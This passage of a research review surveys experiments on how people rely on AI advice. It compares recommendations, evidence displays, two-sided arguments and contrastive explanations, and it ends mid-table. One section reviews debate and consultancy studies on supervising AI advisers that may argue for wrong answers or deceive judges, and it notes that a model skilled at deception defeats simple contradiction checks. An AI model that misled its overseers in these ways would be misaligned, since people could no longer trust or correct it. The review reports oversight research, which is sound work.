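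The two-sided explanations did make people slightly more selective. The one-sided group agreed with the AI 22 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the two-sided group 29 points more often. The gap was 33 points for the group with only the Wikipedia paragraphs, but reading them took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation. With 16 people per group, each seeing four or five of the AI's mistakes on average, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

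Si and colleagues found that the most common reason people gave for their answers was that one side had made the stronger case (42%). Another 27% of the reasons were that both sides had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes conceded that a claim was true when instructed to argue that it was false, or the reverse. This helped readers, but it also meant the two-sided display sometimes gave a recommendation by accident.

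### The adviser and the coin toss

Most other experiments on two-sided argument come from research on "scalable oversight", the problem of how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the advisers information that the judges lacked. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. The researchers also compared AI advisers with more skilled human ones and found that greater skill improved the results of debate but worsened the results of consultancy.

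Khan, Hughes and colleagues found something similar for consultancy with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues write in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges in that study agreed more often with stronger consultants and were therefore less accurate.

A better adviser can lead to worse decisions here because these consultants don't choose their side. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a consultant had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer, however much it knew. A more persuasive consultant therefore does as much harm on half of the questions as it does good on the other half, and probably more harm than good where judges would have been right without it. This design is a sensible way to test whether people can resist an expert who may be deceiving them, but it is a poor imitation of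 recommending AI, which chooses its own side and is usually right more than half the time.

The coin toss matters a great deal in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged scientific claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite sources. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could question the adviser or the two debaters.

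Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01). About two points of that gap existed before any AI had argued, because judges' first answers happened to be slightly better in the debate sessions. The advantage of debate was 15 points among people with mainstream views, but under 5 points and not significant among sceptics.

Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer in about half of the sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when it argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The final figures are close to the 87% and 35% in Si and colleagues' one-sided group, although the two studies used different topics, models and exchange lengths.

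If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right more often, judges would match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debates once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant as accurate as ChatGPT was in the claim-checking experiment (78%), judges would reach about 74%. This projection is rough, because an AI that chooses its own side is probably wrong on different claims than one assigned a side by coin toss. But debate's 10-point advantage clearly depends on the consultant's side being assigned by coin toss.

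The experiment shows that two-sided argument is much safer when an adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, or might be trying to mislead. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool with known accuracy is not in that situation.

### When the AI picks its own side

Recchia and colleagues avoided the coin toss. They took a language model's own answers, chose questions so that it would be right on exactly three of each participant's four, and told people that it was correct most of the time but not always. The 192 participants each got one question about contract law, one about the law of evidence, one about medicine and one about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. (The paper names GPT-4 as the model in some places and GPT-3.5 in others.)

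Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers. Before giving a final answer, everyone could question the AI freely and could press a button to ask it the original question. Both groups could therefore get a recommendation, so the experiment tests the effect of adding two-sided arguments to a recommendation, not of replacing the recommendation with them.

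Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned statistical test found no significant benefit. Copying the AI's original answers would have scored 75%. But the arguments made people more cautious about moving towards the AI's answer, and the group that saw them was more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). Unlike Si and colleagues, the researchers found no matching loss on the questions the AI got right, possibly because people could still ask for the AI's own answer.

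But the analysis of the AI's mistakes was exploratory, and each person saw only one question that the AI got wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 gave the right final answer to that question. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so some people who seemed to resist bad advice had been given the right answer.

Participants who saw the arguments also gave less accurate confidence ratings, with a worse Brier score than the other group (0.376 against 0.329). These scores probably add up the error on both answers, so guessing would earn 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25. Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted the AI more, and the AI was usually right.

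Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did find the trade-off in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), though their judges were weaker language models instead of people. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, debate helped those judges when the stronger model's own answer was wrong and hurt them when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall. The claim-checking experiment showed the same pattern.

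### Why this answer and not yours?

A two-sided argument covers both answers, whether or not the reader is tempted by them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested a more selective approach, in which the AI recommended an answer and explained why it was better than the one the user was likely to have in mind.

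Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, isn't very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates and adds that many people would choose resistance training. It explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A conventional explanation would list everything that makes pilates suitable, including its low intensity and Natalie's liking for indoor group activities. Those details don't help someone whose only mistake was to forget about flexibility.

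The researchers predicted the user's likely choice with a model trained on the answers of other people who had worked without AI. The system still recommends an answer, but it addresses Miller's complaint that conventional explanations leave out the answer the user had in mind.

The 628 participants did five cases alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. On the last five, after adjusting for how people had done on the first five, the average scores were:

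- 32% for people who had never had AI help
- 39% for people who had seen conventional explanations
- 41% when the AI had compared its suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise
- 43% when it had compared its suggestion with the participant's own first choice
- 47% when it had compared its suggestion with the predicted choice.

Only the last of these was significantly better than conventional explanations (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests). The difference was 0.4 questions out of five, a decent gain from 14 practice cases. Buçinca and colleagues found no loss of accuracy while people had the AI's help.

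It is less clear why the comparison worked. If it taught people by correcting their own misconception, comparing the AI's suggestion with their actual choice should have worked at least as well as comparing it with a predicted choice. The lower score for the actual choice could be due to chance, or it could be because participants who already agreed with the AI got a conventional explanation, since there was nothing to compare. The predicted choice was also only marginally better than a random one.

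The comparison with unaided people also needs some caution, because the researchers apparently excluded participants who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the unaided group. That would make the groups with AI look slightly better, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments suggested that people learn from an explanation only when the AI gives no recommendation. The exercise experiment suggests that a better explanation can teach something even alongside a recommendation. It had no group that saw an explanation without a recommendation, so we can't tell which approach teaches more.

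The design has a weakness when the AI is wrong, as it was in four of the 14 exercises. The researchers made it recommend the most tempting wrong exercise and compare that with the next most tempting wrong one. Participants then read an explanation of why one wrong exercise was better than another. The comparison left out the right answer, which evidence about all seven exercises would have included.

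### Reasons, highlights and documents

Written reasoning seems to be more persuasive than other ways of explaining the same verdict. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Every participant used five displays: no AI, the AI's label ("correct" or "incorrect"), the label with written reasoning, the label with highlighted passages, and the label with both.

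No display showed the highlights or the reasoning without the label, so we can learn from the study how each one changes people's response to a recommendation, but not whether either would work as evidence.

The AI was right 80% of the time. Averaged over all 95 people, overreliance was 71% with the label alone, 72% with highlights and 77% with written reasoning. Underreliance was 17%, 15% and 14%, respectively. Written reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance by statistically significant amounts, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. The pattern was the same with the skin images, and written reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy.

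Without AI, participants gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time, so most of the 71% "overreliance" with the label would have occurred anyway. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the rate was 51% without help and 44% with two-sided explanations, only a small improvement. Much of the apparent benefit came from comparing two-sided explanations with one-sided ones, which had made participants do worse than with no help.

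The tutors followed bad advice less often than the public did, but they rejected more good advice and were slightly less accurate overall (71% against 75%). Expertise that makes people more sceptical of the AI doesn't necessarily help them distinguish good advice from bad.

If prose is so persuasive, it might be better to let people read the documents themselves. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) let 208 people open the two documents behind an AI's verdict on each of eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was. One group got no explanation, another read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

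People used the documents much more than earlier research had led the researchers to expect. In a study where the sources were links to other websites, participants had opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. Here the documents opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. When asked what they had based their decisions on, people named the documents in 68% of cases, the AI's explanation in 52% and its verdict in 41%. (The 52% includes people whose "explanation" merely restated the verdict. Among the others it was about 60%.)

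Before the main experiment, Warren and colleagues asked a few people to think aloud while they judged whether claims were true or false, with no time limit. Most of the time, people read the documents and ignored the AI, since they could answer the question without it. The researchers wanted to study how people respond to an AI, so they changed the task to give participants five minutes per claim and make them choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

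The change was reasonable for the study's purpose, but it removed the behaviour that matters most here. Given good documents and enough time, the first participants had used a recommending AI as a search engine. That was only three people, but their behaviour is a good reason to ask what AI argument adds when the documents are short enough to read.

In the main experiment, participants chose to use the prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. These figures aren't comparable with those for one-sided explanations, though they look better, because someone who chooses to "do more research" hasn't judged the claim. Choosing that option when the AI is right is cautious, which isn't quite the same as being mistaken. The display of certainty may also have put people off using the prediction. One example gave a verdict of "False" with 31% certainty, which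 a reader could reasonably take to mean that the claim was probably true.

Every participant had both the documents and the verdict, so Warren and colleagues can't show how much the documents protected anyone. The claim-checking experiment offers a better comparison. People who saw only the Wikipedia paragraphs were right on 54% of the claims the AI had misjudged, and people who also saw its explanation were right on 43%. Si and colleagues give no p-value for this drop, and the groups were small, but the result suggests that a wrong recommendation can still mislead people who have the evidence.

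Recchia and colleagues found the same danger in another, larger experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw the AI's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They were right 73–74% of the time, no better than the AI's 75%. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. People who look for evidence after seeing a recommendation can easily end up looking for reasons to agree with it. Half of the freelancers had also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI, but it didn't help.

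### Equal space for unequal cases

Journalists call it false balance to give both sides of a question equal space when the evidence strongly favours one. An AI that argues both sides does this by design. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 95% likely. Two paragraphs of equal length hide how lopsided the case is, whereas a chart like those in the house-price experiment would show it, provided the model was right about the house. A reader who concludes that the two sides are equally likely and states 50% confidence will have a Brier score of 0.25, while one who states 95% will average about 0.05.

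Language models can also make up facts to support a false claim. One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, but he was fifth according to the Wikipedia evidence. When ChatGPT had to argue that the claim was true, it wrote that he was third, and its argument misled some participants. The competing image maps for X-rays may have a similar problem.

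The main sign of harm is that accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims where the AI's verdict was right, though people with no help were right on only 61% of those claims. False balance may not be the cause of the fall, because the two-sided group also didn't see the AI's verdict, and hiding the prediction was enough to raise underreliance sharply in the house-price experiment. Nobody in the claim-checking experiment saw a one-sided explanation without a verdict, so the two effects can't be separated.

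In Rahman and colleagues' debates, giving both sides equal time did more good than harm. Mainstream judges abandoned the right answer in about 13% of the sessions they began with it, and corrected a wrong answer in about 43% of the sessions they began with one. This is encouraging because experts had checked the claims against published research, so one side was wrong in each debate. But the researchers deliberately picked claims whose false versions sounded plausible, so how people respond when one side has almost no case is still an open question.

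Readers can sometimes tell from an argument itself that it is wrong. One of Si and colleagues' participants thought the supporting explanation seemed to be "trying too hard". When ChatGPT conceded the point it was supposed to dispute, readers could see that little could be said against it. Among people who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason was that the explanation had contradicted itself (41%).

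These clues came from a 2023 model that argued clumsily. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. A debate might work better, because each side can point out the other's errors. ChatGPT wrote its two paragraphs about Torre separately, so neither included a correction of the other's mistake about his ranking. The finding that more skilled debaters helped judges gives this idea some support, although those debaters were people.

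An AI could correct false balance by telling readers how strong each side is, much as Kornowicz graded individual arguments in his income experiment. But readers could then usually work out which answer the AI favours, as they could by adding up the house-price bars. A display therefore becomes more like a recommendation as it shows more accurately how lopsided the evidence is.

None of these experiments tested how much false balance matters. Researchers could test this using some claims with evenly balanced evidence and others with very lopsided evidence. Some people would see two arguments of equal length for each claim, and others would see the same arguments with their strength marked. If false balance does harm, people who see the unmarked arguments should do worse, mainly on the lopsided claims.

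## What do evidence designs cost in time, effort and good advice refused?

Reading evidence added 10 to 20 seconds to each decision in two of the experiments that timed people. It is less clear whether it also made the work feel harder. The good advice people refuse when they can't see the AI's answer matters more for accuracy. The house-price results suggest that evidence produces more correct answers than a recommendation only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. Several of the AIs in these experiments were more accurate than that.

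### Where the time goes

| Experiment | Time with a recommendation | Time with evidence | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (Le and colleagues) | 17.9 minutes in all | 18.1 minutes in all | Not reported |
| Incomes (Kornowicz) | 41 seconds per case | 56 seconds displayed, 52 on request, 57 together with a recommendation | No significant difference |
| Word puzzles (Benk and Miller) | 29 seconds per puzzle | 49 seconds per puzzle | Measured, but no result given |
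| Sepsis (Fredriksdotter and colleagues) | Shorter with a fixed explanation | Longer with interactive exploration (prediction also visible) | Higher with exploration |
| Trauma (Mastrianni and colleagues) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not reported |

The income experiment is the most informative about time because it compared groups given a recommendation, evidence, both or neither. People took 41 seconds per case whether they had no AI or saw only a recommendation. Evidence added 15 seconds without a recommendation and 16 seconds with one. Recommendations changed the time by less than a second, with or without evidence, so the extra time presumably went into reading the evidence.

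An AI that recommends therefore takes just as long to use as Miller's design if it explains its recommendations in the same detail and people read the explanations.

People who could request evidence were the fastest of the three groups with evidence, though not significantly. Kornowicz had predicted they would be the slowest, since they also had to decide whether to click. They may have been faster because over a third of them skipped some of the evidence. If those who opened everything took 56 seconds, like the group with displayed evidence, the others averaged about 44, hardly more than people with no evidence to read.

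In the house-price study, by contrast, the groups took nearly equal time. Le and colleagues had expected the evidence group to finish sooner, and they conclude that evidence at least takes no longer. The times were close partly because all three groups had bars to read. But the evidence group had three charts for each house and the recommending group had one, so you would still expect the evidence group to take somewhat longer.

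The experiment could easily have missed a slowdown from evidence because completion times varied so much. The rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 minutes faster with evidence to 2.7 minutes slower. Over 12 houses, 2.7 minutes is about 14 seconds per house, close to the time that displaying evidence added in the income experiment, so the two results are compatible.

The gap was biggest for the word puzzles. At the average speeds, a person would get through about 124 puzzles an hour with only a verdict and 74 with evidence. Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy, so there is no sign that the extra time improved answers. They give average times only for the fastest and slowest groups, which leaves out the people who had a verdict and could also explore alternatives. That group's time would have shown whether reading caused the delay here too.

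In the trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues found no effect of the display on when doctors gave their first answer (p = 0.87) or their final one (p = 0.34). But the recordings set the pace and doctors had limited time to answer, so no display could have slowed them down much. Doctors could also glance at the summary while they listened. Evidence that they had to open and compare would take their attention away from the patient.

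An early recommendation may help when time is short. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people chose medications under time pressure. Participants answered faster when the AI gave its recommendation before their first decision than when it gave it afterward, and they were about as accurate.

### Does it feel like more work?

Miller expected his design to take more mental effort, but in the income experiment it took hardly any more. On the NASA-TLX scale of 0 to 100, average reported workload was 26 with no AI, 27.5 with a recommendation, 28 with evidence on request and 29 with displayed evidence. The rough interval for the difference between displayed evidence and a recommendation is −2 to +6 points, so a large increase is unlikely, at least in a task like this one.

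Participants judged only four people, though, and the evidence added about a minute in total. Kornowicz suggests that this may be too little to feel demanding. At that rate, someone with 40 cases would spend an extra ten minutes and might well notice.

The clinicians in the sepsis experiment rated the fixed explanation 85.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and the interactive version 71.3. They also reported a higher workload with the interactive version and took longer over each task. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, even with only 17 participants.

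Both versions displayed the prediction, so the extra work came from exploring, not from lacking a recommendation. Miller's design would probably have the same problem, because he wants users to explore. The clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the interactive version's output, without a matching rise in accuracy. Several participants independently proposed combining the two versions. Fredriksdotter and colleagues similarly recommend a simple display by default, with interactive features available to those who want them.

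A detailed display can still be less work than no display. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics reported a significantly lower workload with an interactive AI than without it (p = 0.023). The AI spared them much of the slow work of gathering and analysing patient data. Junior clinicians used it to structure their analysis and work faster, while senior ones spent extra time questioning its logic. This comparison supports using such a system over having none, but a plain recommendation might have been easier still.

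### When is checking worth the effort?

People may skip evidence because reading it seems to take more effort than it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice of this kind rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so she will do it unless checking is easy enough, or a correct answer valuable enough, to make the effort worthwhile.

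They tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested. Others also saw its path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but not in mazes of 10 by 10, presumably because people could solve the small ones easily anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find one.

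The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path drawn, and about as often as people who got no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong suggestion.

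These results could occur even if people weren't weighing costs and benefits, because a blue line through a wall is easy to notice. A further experiment with 114 people is better evidence that people do weigh them, because it changed the reward but kept the mazes and the AI's help the same. Participants earned 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents.

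In the same experiment, the drawn path reduced overreliance by more than twice as much as the larger bonus, on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. Making the AI easier to check may therefore reduce overreliance more than raising the stakes, though a 50-cent bonus is a poor proxy for stakes such as a patient's life. Participants were also willing to give up about two cents more per maze, out of a possible ten, for a drawn path than for a written one.

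This account could explain why some people in the income experiment skipped the evidence, as Kornowicz himself suggests. The evidence was a bar for each of the person's characteristics, so reading it may have taken about as much effort as judging the characteristics directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect little benefit from an explanation like that. They think this is why many earlier experiments found no reduction in overreliance.

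But the mazes differ from the other tasks in a more basic way, because a path that goes through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. A bar chart of a house's features can't do that, and the participants who studied the six blue bars for house 9 had no way of finding the mistake in them. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used "perfect" explanations, and they warn that explanations like the SHAP values in the income experiment give only a rough understanding of the model and don't necessarily reveal whether its answer is true. People can study such evidence for as long as they like without catching the error. It would help them to have evidence they can check against something outside the model, such as the original X-ray or a source document.

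People may rely too much on AI answers even when checking them is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in a computer simulation that making checking easier did not by itself prevent widespread overreliance, because the simulated users were still influenced by others who didn't check. Making the checks visible to others did help. A simulation can't establish that real colleagues behave this way, but if they do, experiments in which everyone works alone would miss the effect.

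### How accurate must the AI be before a recommendation is better?

In the house-price experiment, overreliance was 20.56 percentage points lower with evidence than with a recommendation, and underreliance was 6.61 points higher. Because the AI was wrong on half of the houses, the drop in overreliance outweighed the rise in underreliance. The net benefit would be smaller with a more accurate AI, since people would have fewer errors to avoid and more good advice to refuse.

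If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the change in the share of correct answers is:

*gain from evidence* = (1 − a) × 20.56 − a × 6.61

The gain is zero when:

*a* = 20.56 ÷ (20.56 + 6.61) ≈ 76%

When the AI was right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, people were 7 percentage points more accurate with evidence than with a recommendation. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would be about 4 points less accurate with evidence. Out of 100 houses, they would avoid two of the AI's mistakes that they would have made with a recommendation, but would get six other houses wrong by departing from good advice.

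The same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of only 46% for the explanation-only design. Hiding the prediction without adding evidence about the other price bands would therefore help only if the AI was wrong more often than right. For the two-sided explanations in the claim-checking experiment, the break-even accuracy was about 60%.

In the income experiment the AI was right 75% of the time, so this calculation would predict almost no difference between presenting evidence and giving a recommendation. Kornowicz found no significant difference, which is consistent with that prediction, but his task was so different that the result hardly tests it.

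Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that overall accuracy was about the same whether people saw an AI's advice immediately, on request, or only after their own answer disagreed with the AI's. They warn that delaying advice makes people reject more correct advice, which is a bigger concern when the AI is as accurate as theirs (92.5%). Their own results on this are mixed. People rejected correct advice in 4.0% of decisions when it appeared only after a disagreement, compared with 5.6% when it appeared immediately.

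The 76% break-even point is a rough guide, partly because the reliance figures come from only about 100 people in each group. If chance affected the two differences independently, a rough 95% interval runs from about 60% to 94%. That range includes 80%, so this estimate alone is not a sound basis for choosing a design for an 80% accurate AI.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who avoids the AI's wrong answer finds the right one. This is true if Le and colleagues used their printed formula for overreliance, but under their verbal definition some people will have swapped one wrong price band for the other. If half of those who avoided a wrong prediction found the right band, as they would by guessing between the remaining two, the benefit of evidence shrinks to 10.28 points and the break-even accuracy falls to 10.28 ÷ (10.28 + 6.61), or about 61%. If fewer than about a third found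 it, the recommendation would have been better even in the original experiment.

A third assumption, that people's reliance on the AI doesn't depend on its accuracy, is probably wrong. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance to the accuracy of a face-matching system, even when they hadn't been told how accurate it was. With a very accurate AI, people who see recommendations might learn to refuse fewer of them, which would strengthen the case for recommending. But people who see evidence might also learn to follow the longest bars, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

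A better AI is also likely to make different errors. An AI that is right 90% of the time may fail mainly on unusual cases, where ordinary evidence is less likely to help anyone find the right answer.

Finally, the calculation weights every wrong answer equally. With a 90% accurate AI, presenting evidence would still be better if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong were at least three times as harmful as mistakes on the others. That could be true of a diagnostic tool that handles common conditions well but misses a rare, dangerous one, though it is less plausible for house prices.

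A system could recommend an answer when it is probably right and present only evidence when it isn't. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw explanations but got recommendations only on cases where the AI was more likely to be correct, which reduced overreliance. However, this approach depends on identifying when the AI is likely to be wrong. The house-price model would still have recommended "medium" for house 9 if its confidence in that answer was high.

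## Do these experiments measure what they claim to measure?

The experiments measure how people's answers change with the display, but "overreliance" is a misleading name for part of what they found. People can't rely on a prediction they haven't seen, so when the AI's prediction is hidden, the score only counts the wrong answers that a participant shares with the AI. Le and colleagues partly acknowledge this by explaining that they measured "agreement" with the model in the two groups that saw no recommendation, but they still report all three groups' scores as overreliance and compare them directly.

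*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude. Overrelying means adopting a wrong output or delegating a decision when one shouldn't. By that definition, people can overrely on evidence too, because a bar chart is also an output. A participant who followed the six blue bars for house 9 to the wrong price band relied on the AI. But another participant could have picked the same band from the house's features without looking at the bars, and both would get the same score.

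### Whose mistakes are they?

Suppose 50% of people without AI would give the same wrong answer as the AI on a set of houses, and a group shown evidence has an "overreliance" of 53%. The difference is only 3 points, so there is almost no sign that the evidence influenced anyone. If the unaided figure were 35%, the same 53% would mean that the evidence had led many people into the AI's mistakes. If it were 65%, the evidence would have prevented mistakes that people would make on their own.

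The evidence group in the house-price experiment scored 53%, but there was no unaided group, so we don't know which of these happened. Someone guessing at random among three bands would match the AI's wrong answer a third of the time. People working without the AI would probably match it more often than that, because Le and colleagues chose six houses that the AI got wrong, and people often misjudge the same houses for the same reason. For example, both would overestimate the price of a well-built house in a good location that sold cheaply.

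The explanation-only group gives a rough idea of what unaided people might have done, since its members often ignored the bars and judged the house directly. They matched the AI on 54% of the houses it got wrong and 59% of those it got right. If unaided people would have done the same, the evidence about all three bands did no harm where the AI was wrong and helped a lot where it was right. But this is a guess, because some people in this group did try to work out what the bars meant.

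The missing control group doesn't undermine the comparison between displays. Le and colleagues assigned people at random and gave everyone the same houses. People's own mistakes should therefore be about equally common in every group, so they can't explain the 21-point gap. It's still unclear whether evidence protects people from the AI's errors or whether a recommendation adds errors that evidence doesn't. In the second case, switching the AI off would reduce overreliance just as well.

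Kornowicz and Benk and Miller included unaided groups in their experiments on incomes and word puzzles, but neither paper reports overreliance. So none of the three direct comparisons with lay people has both a measure of overreliance and the unaided baseline needed to interpret it.

### Answers before and after

Many researchers now avoid the problem of shared mistakes by asking people to answer twice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people rely on AI advice. Ten of them scored reliance much as Le and colleagues did, from the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that this method can't distinguish relying on the AI from happening to agree with it. If the AI is wrong and the person also starts out wrong but then finds the right answer alone, the method still counts this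 as "appropriate reliance".

Another ten studies used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The participant answers alone, sees the advice and answers again:

*relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that she corrects after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

*relative self-reliance* = right first answers that she keeps after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

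Suppose a participant judges 20 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is wrong on eight of them. Before seeing its advice, she gets four of those eight right. She then switches one of the four to the AI's wrong answer and keeps the other three, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. By the usual formula her overreliance is 5/8, or 63%, although she had made four of those five mistakes before seeing the advice. On the other 12 cases, she starts with six wrong answers and corrects three after seeing the advice, so her relative AI reliance is 50%.

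(The remaining two studies used a third scheme, in which a person who corrects her mistake on the AI's advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". In Schemmer's scheme the same act is "correct AI reliance". It's worth checking what a paper means by the word before comparing its figures with anyone else's.)

Before-and-after measures are clearly better for recommendations, but they suit evidence much less well because they depend on how people respond to an answer from the AI, and an evidence display doesn't give one. Researchers could instead count how often participants switch to the AI's hidden prediction. But a participant who switches after looking at the charts may simply have benefited from a second look at the case, as the doctors in the X-ray study may have.

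Asking people for a first answer could also distort the measured difference between the designs. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice was one of the cognitive forcing functions that reduced overreliance in the meal-photograph experiment, so it could make people who get recommendations more careful than they would normally be. It could also make people who get evidence defend the answer they have already given.

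Each participant would also provide few cases to count. Someone who starts with the right answer on half of the six houses that the AI misjudged has only three chances to show self-reliance. In the income experiment, the average participant saw one person whom the AI had misjudged, so many participants would have had no chance to show it.

Varying the evidence instead might work better. Researchers could show the same house to two randomly chosen groups, one with charts from a model that judged it correctly and one with charts from a model that got it wrong. People's own mistakes would largely cancel out, so the difference in how often the two groups chose the wrong band would measure the influence of the bad evidence. Howard and colleagues did something similar with the labels on their pairs of faces.

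### The experimenter decides how often the AI is wrong

Le and colleagues chose their houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Benk and Miller calibrated their simulated AI to be wrong 30% of the time. Kornowicz's AI was wrong for 25% of the people in his pool, which is closer to the model's natural error rate because he required the pool to be about as hard for the AI as the full test set.

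These choices determine how much reducing overreliance helps, since it helps only when the AI is wrong. The house-price results therefore favour presenting evidence only up to a certain level of AI accuracy.

There is a good reason to test people with a bad AI, though, because a good one would make too few mistakes in a short experiment to measure overreliance. If the AI in the house-price experiment had been right 95% of the time and the houses had been chosen at random, nearly nine in ten participants would have seen at most one mistake in 12 houses. A participant would have had to judge about 120 houses to see six mistakes. So I don't think the 50% error rate is a flaw when the goal is to measure overreliance and underreliance separately, but it is a problem when someone reads the overall accuracy as a forecast for a real product.

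The results depend on which mistakes the experiment included, as well as how many. The model was fairly certain about three of the six houses it got wrong, and the bars tend to look convincing when the model is confidently wrong. A model's natural mistakes would probably include more close calls like house 6, where people could see from the evidence for two bands that either could be right. The choice of mistakes may therefore have led the experiment to understate the benefit of evidence.

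People could also overrely on a very accurate AI more than any of these experiments suggest, because they have little reason to keep checking software that is wrong once in 20 cases.

### Do long experiments make people careless?

Giving everyone 120 houses would create a different problem, because people may stop paying attention. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) asks whether the long series of tasks in many experiments caused some of the overreliance researchers found. The earlier studies it lists gave each participant 20 to 50 cases.

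The 47 participants each read 50 short biographies and chose the person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction displayed above the text. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI was wrong exactly once in each block. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, some people also saw words highlighted to explain the prediction.

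Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block (p = 0.001) in every group except the one with short sessions and no explanations, where it fell slightly. For people who did everything in one session, fitted overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while their time per biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. Block order was random, so harder biographies at the end can't explain the trend. Practice could explain the greater speed but probably not the greater overreliance, since you would expect practice to make people better at spotting mistakes.

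Short sessions didn't reduce overreliance as the researchers had predicted. One analysis found significantly more overreliance with short sessions, but it treated block averages as independent observations even though the same few people produced all of them. The comparison of individual participants is more trustworthy and found no significant difference (p = 0.21). Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the experiment may have annoyed them more than it rested them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether overreliance rises because experiments are long or because people come to trust an AI more as they use it.

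Overreliance rises too slowly to explain the house-price result. At 1.5 points per five cases, it would increase by only about 3 points between the first house and the twelfth, but the gap between the recommending group and the evidence group was 21 points. Le and colleagues showed the houses in random order, so they could check for a trend in their own data. A trend is more likely in the word puzzles, because participants did 20 of them and those given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, said "yes" more readily in the second half.

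A long run of similar cases is realistic for some work, such as reading medical images all day. But Miller intended his design for infrequent decisions, and an experiment with dozens of similar cases in a row is a poor test of those.

### How much of Miller's proposal have people tried?

The three direct experiments with lay people tested only a small part of what Miller proposed.

| What Miller had in mind | House prices | Incomes | Word puzzles |
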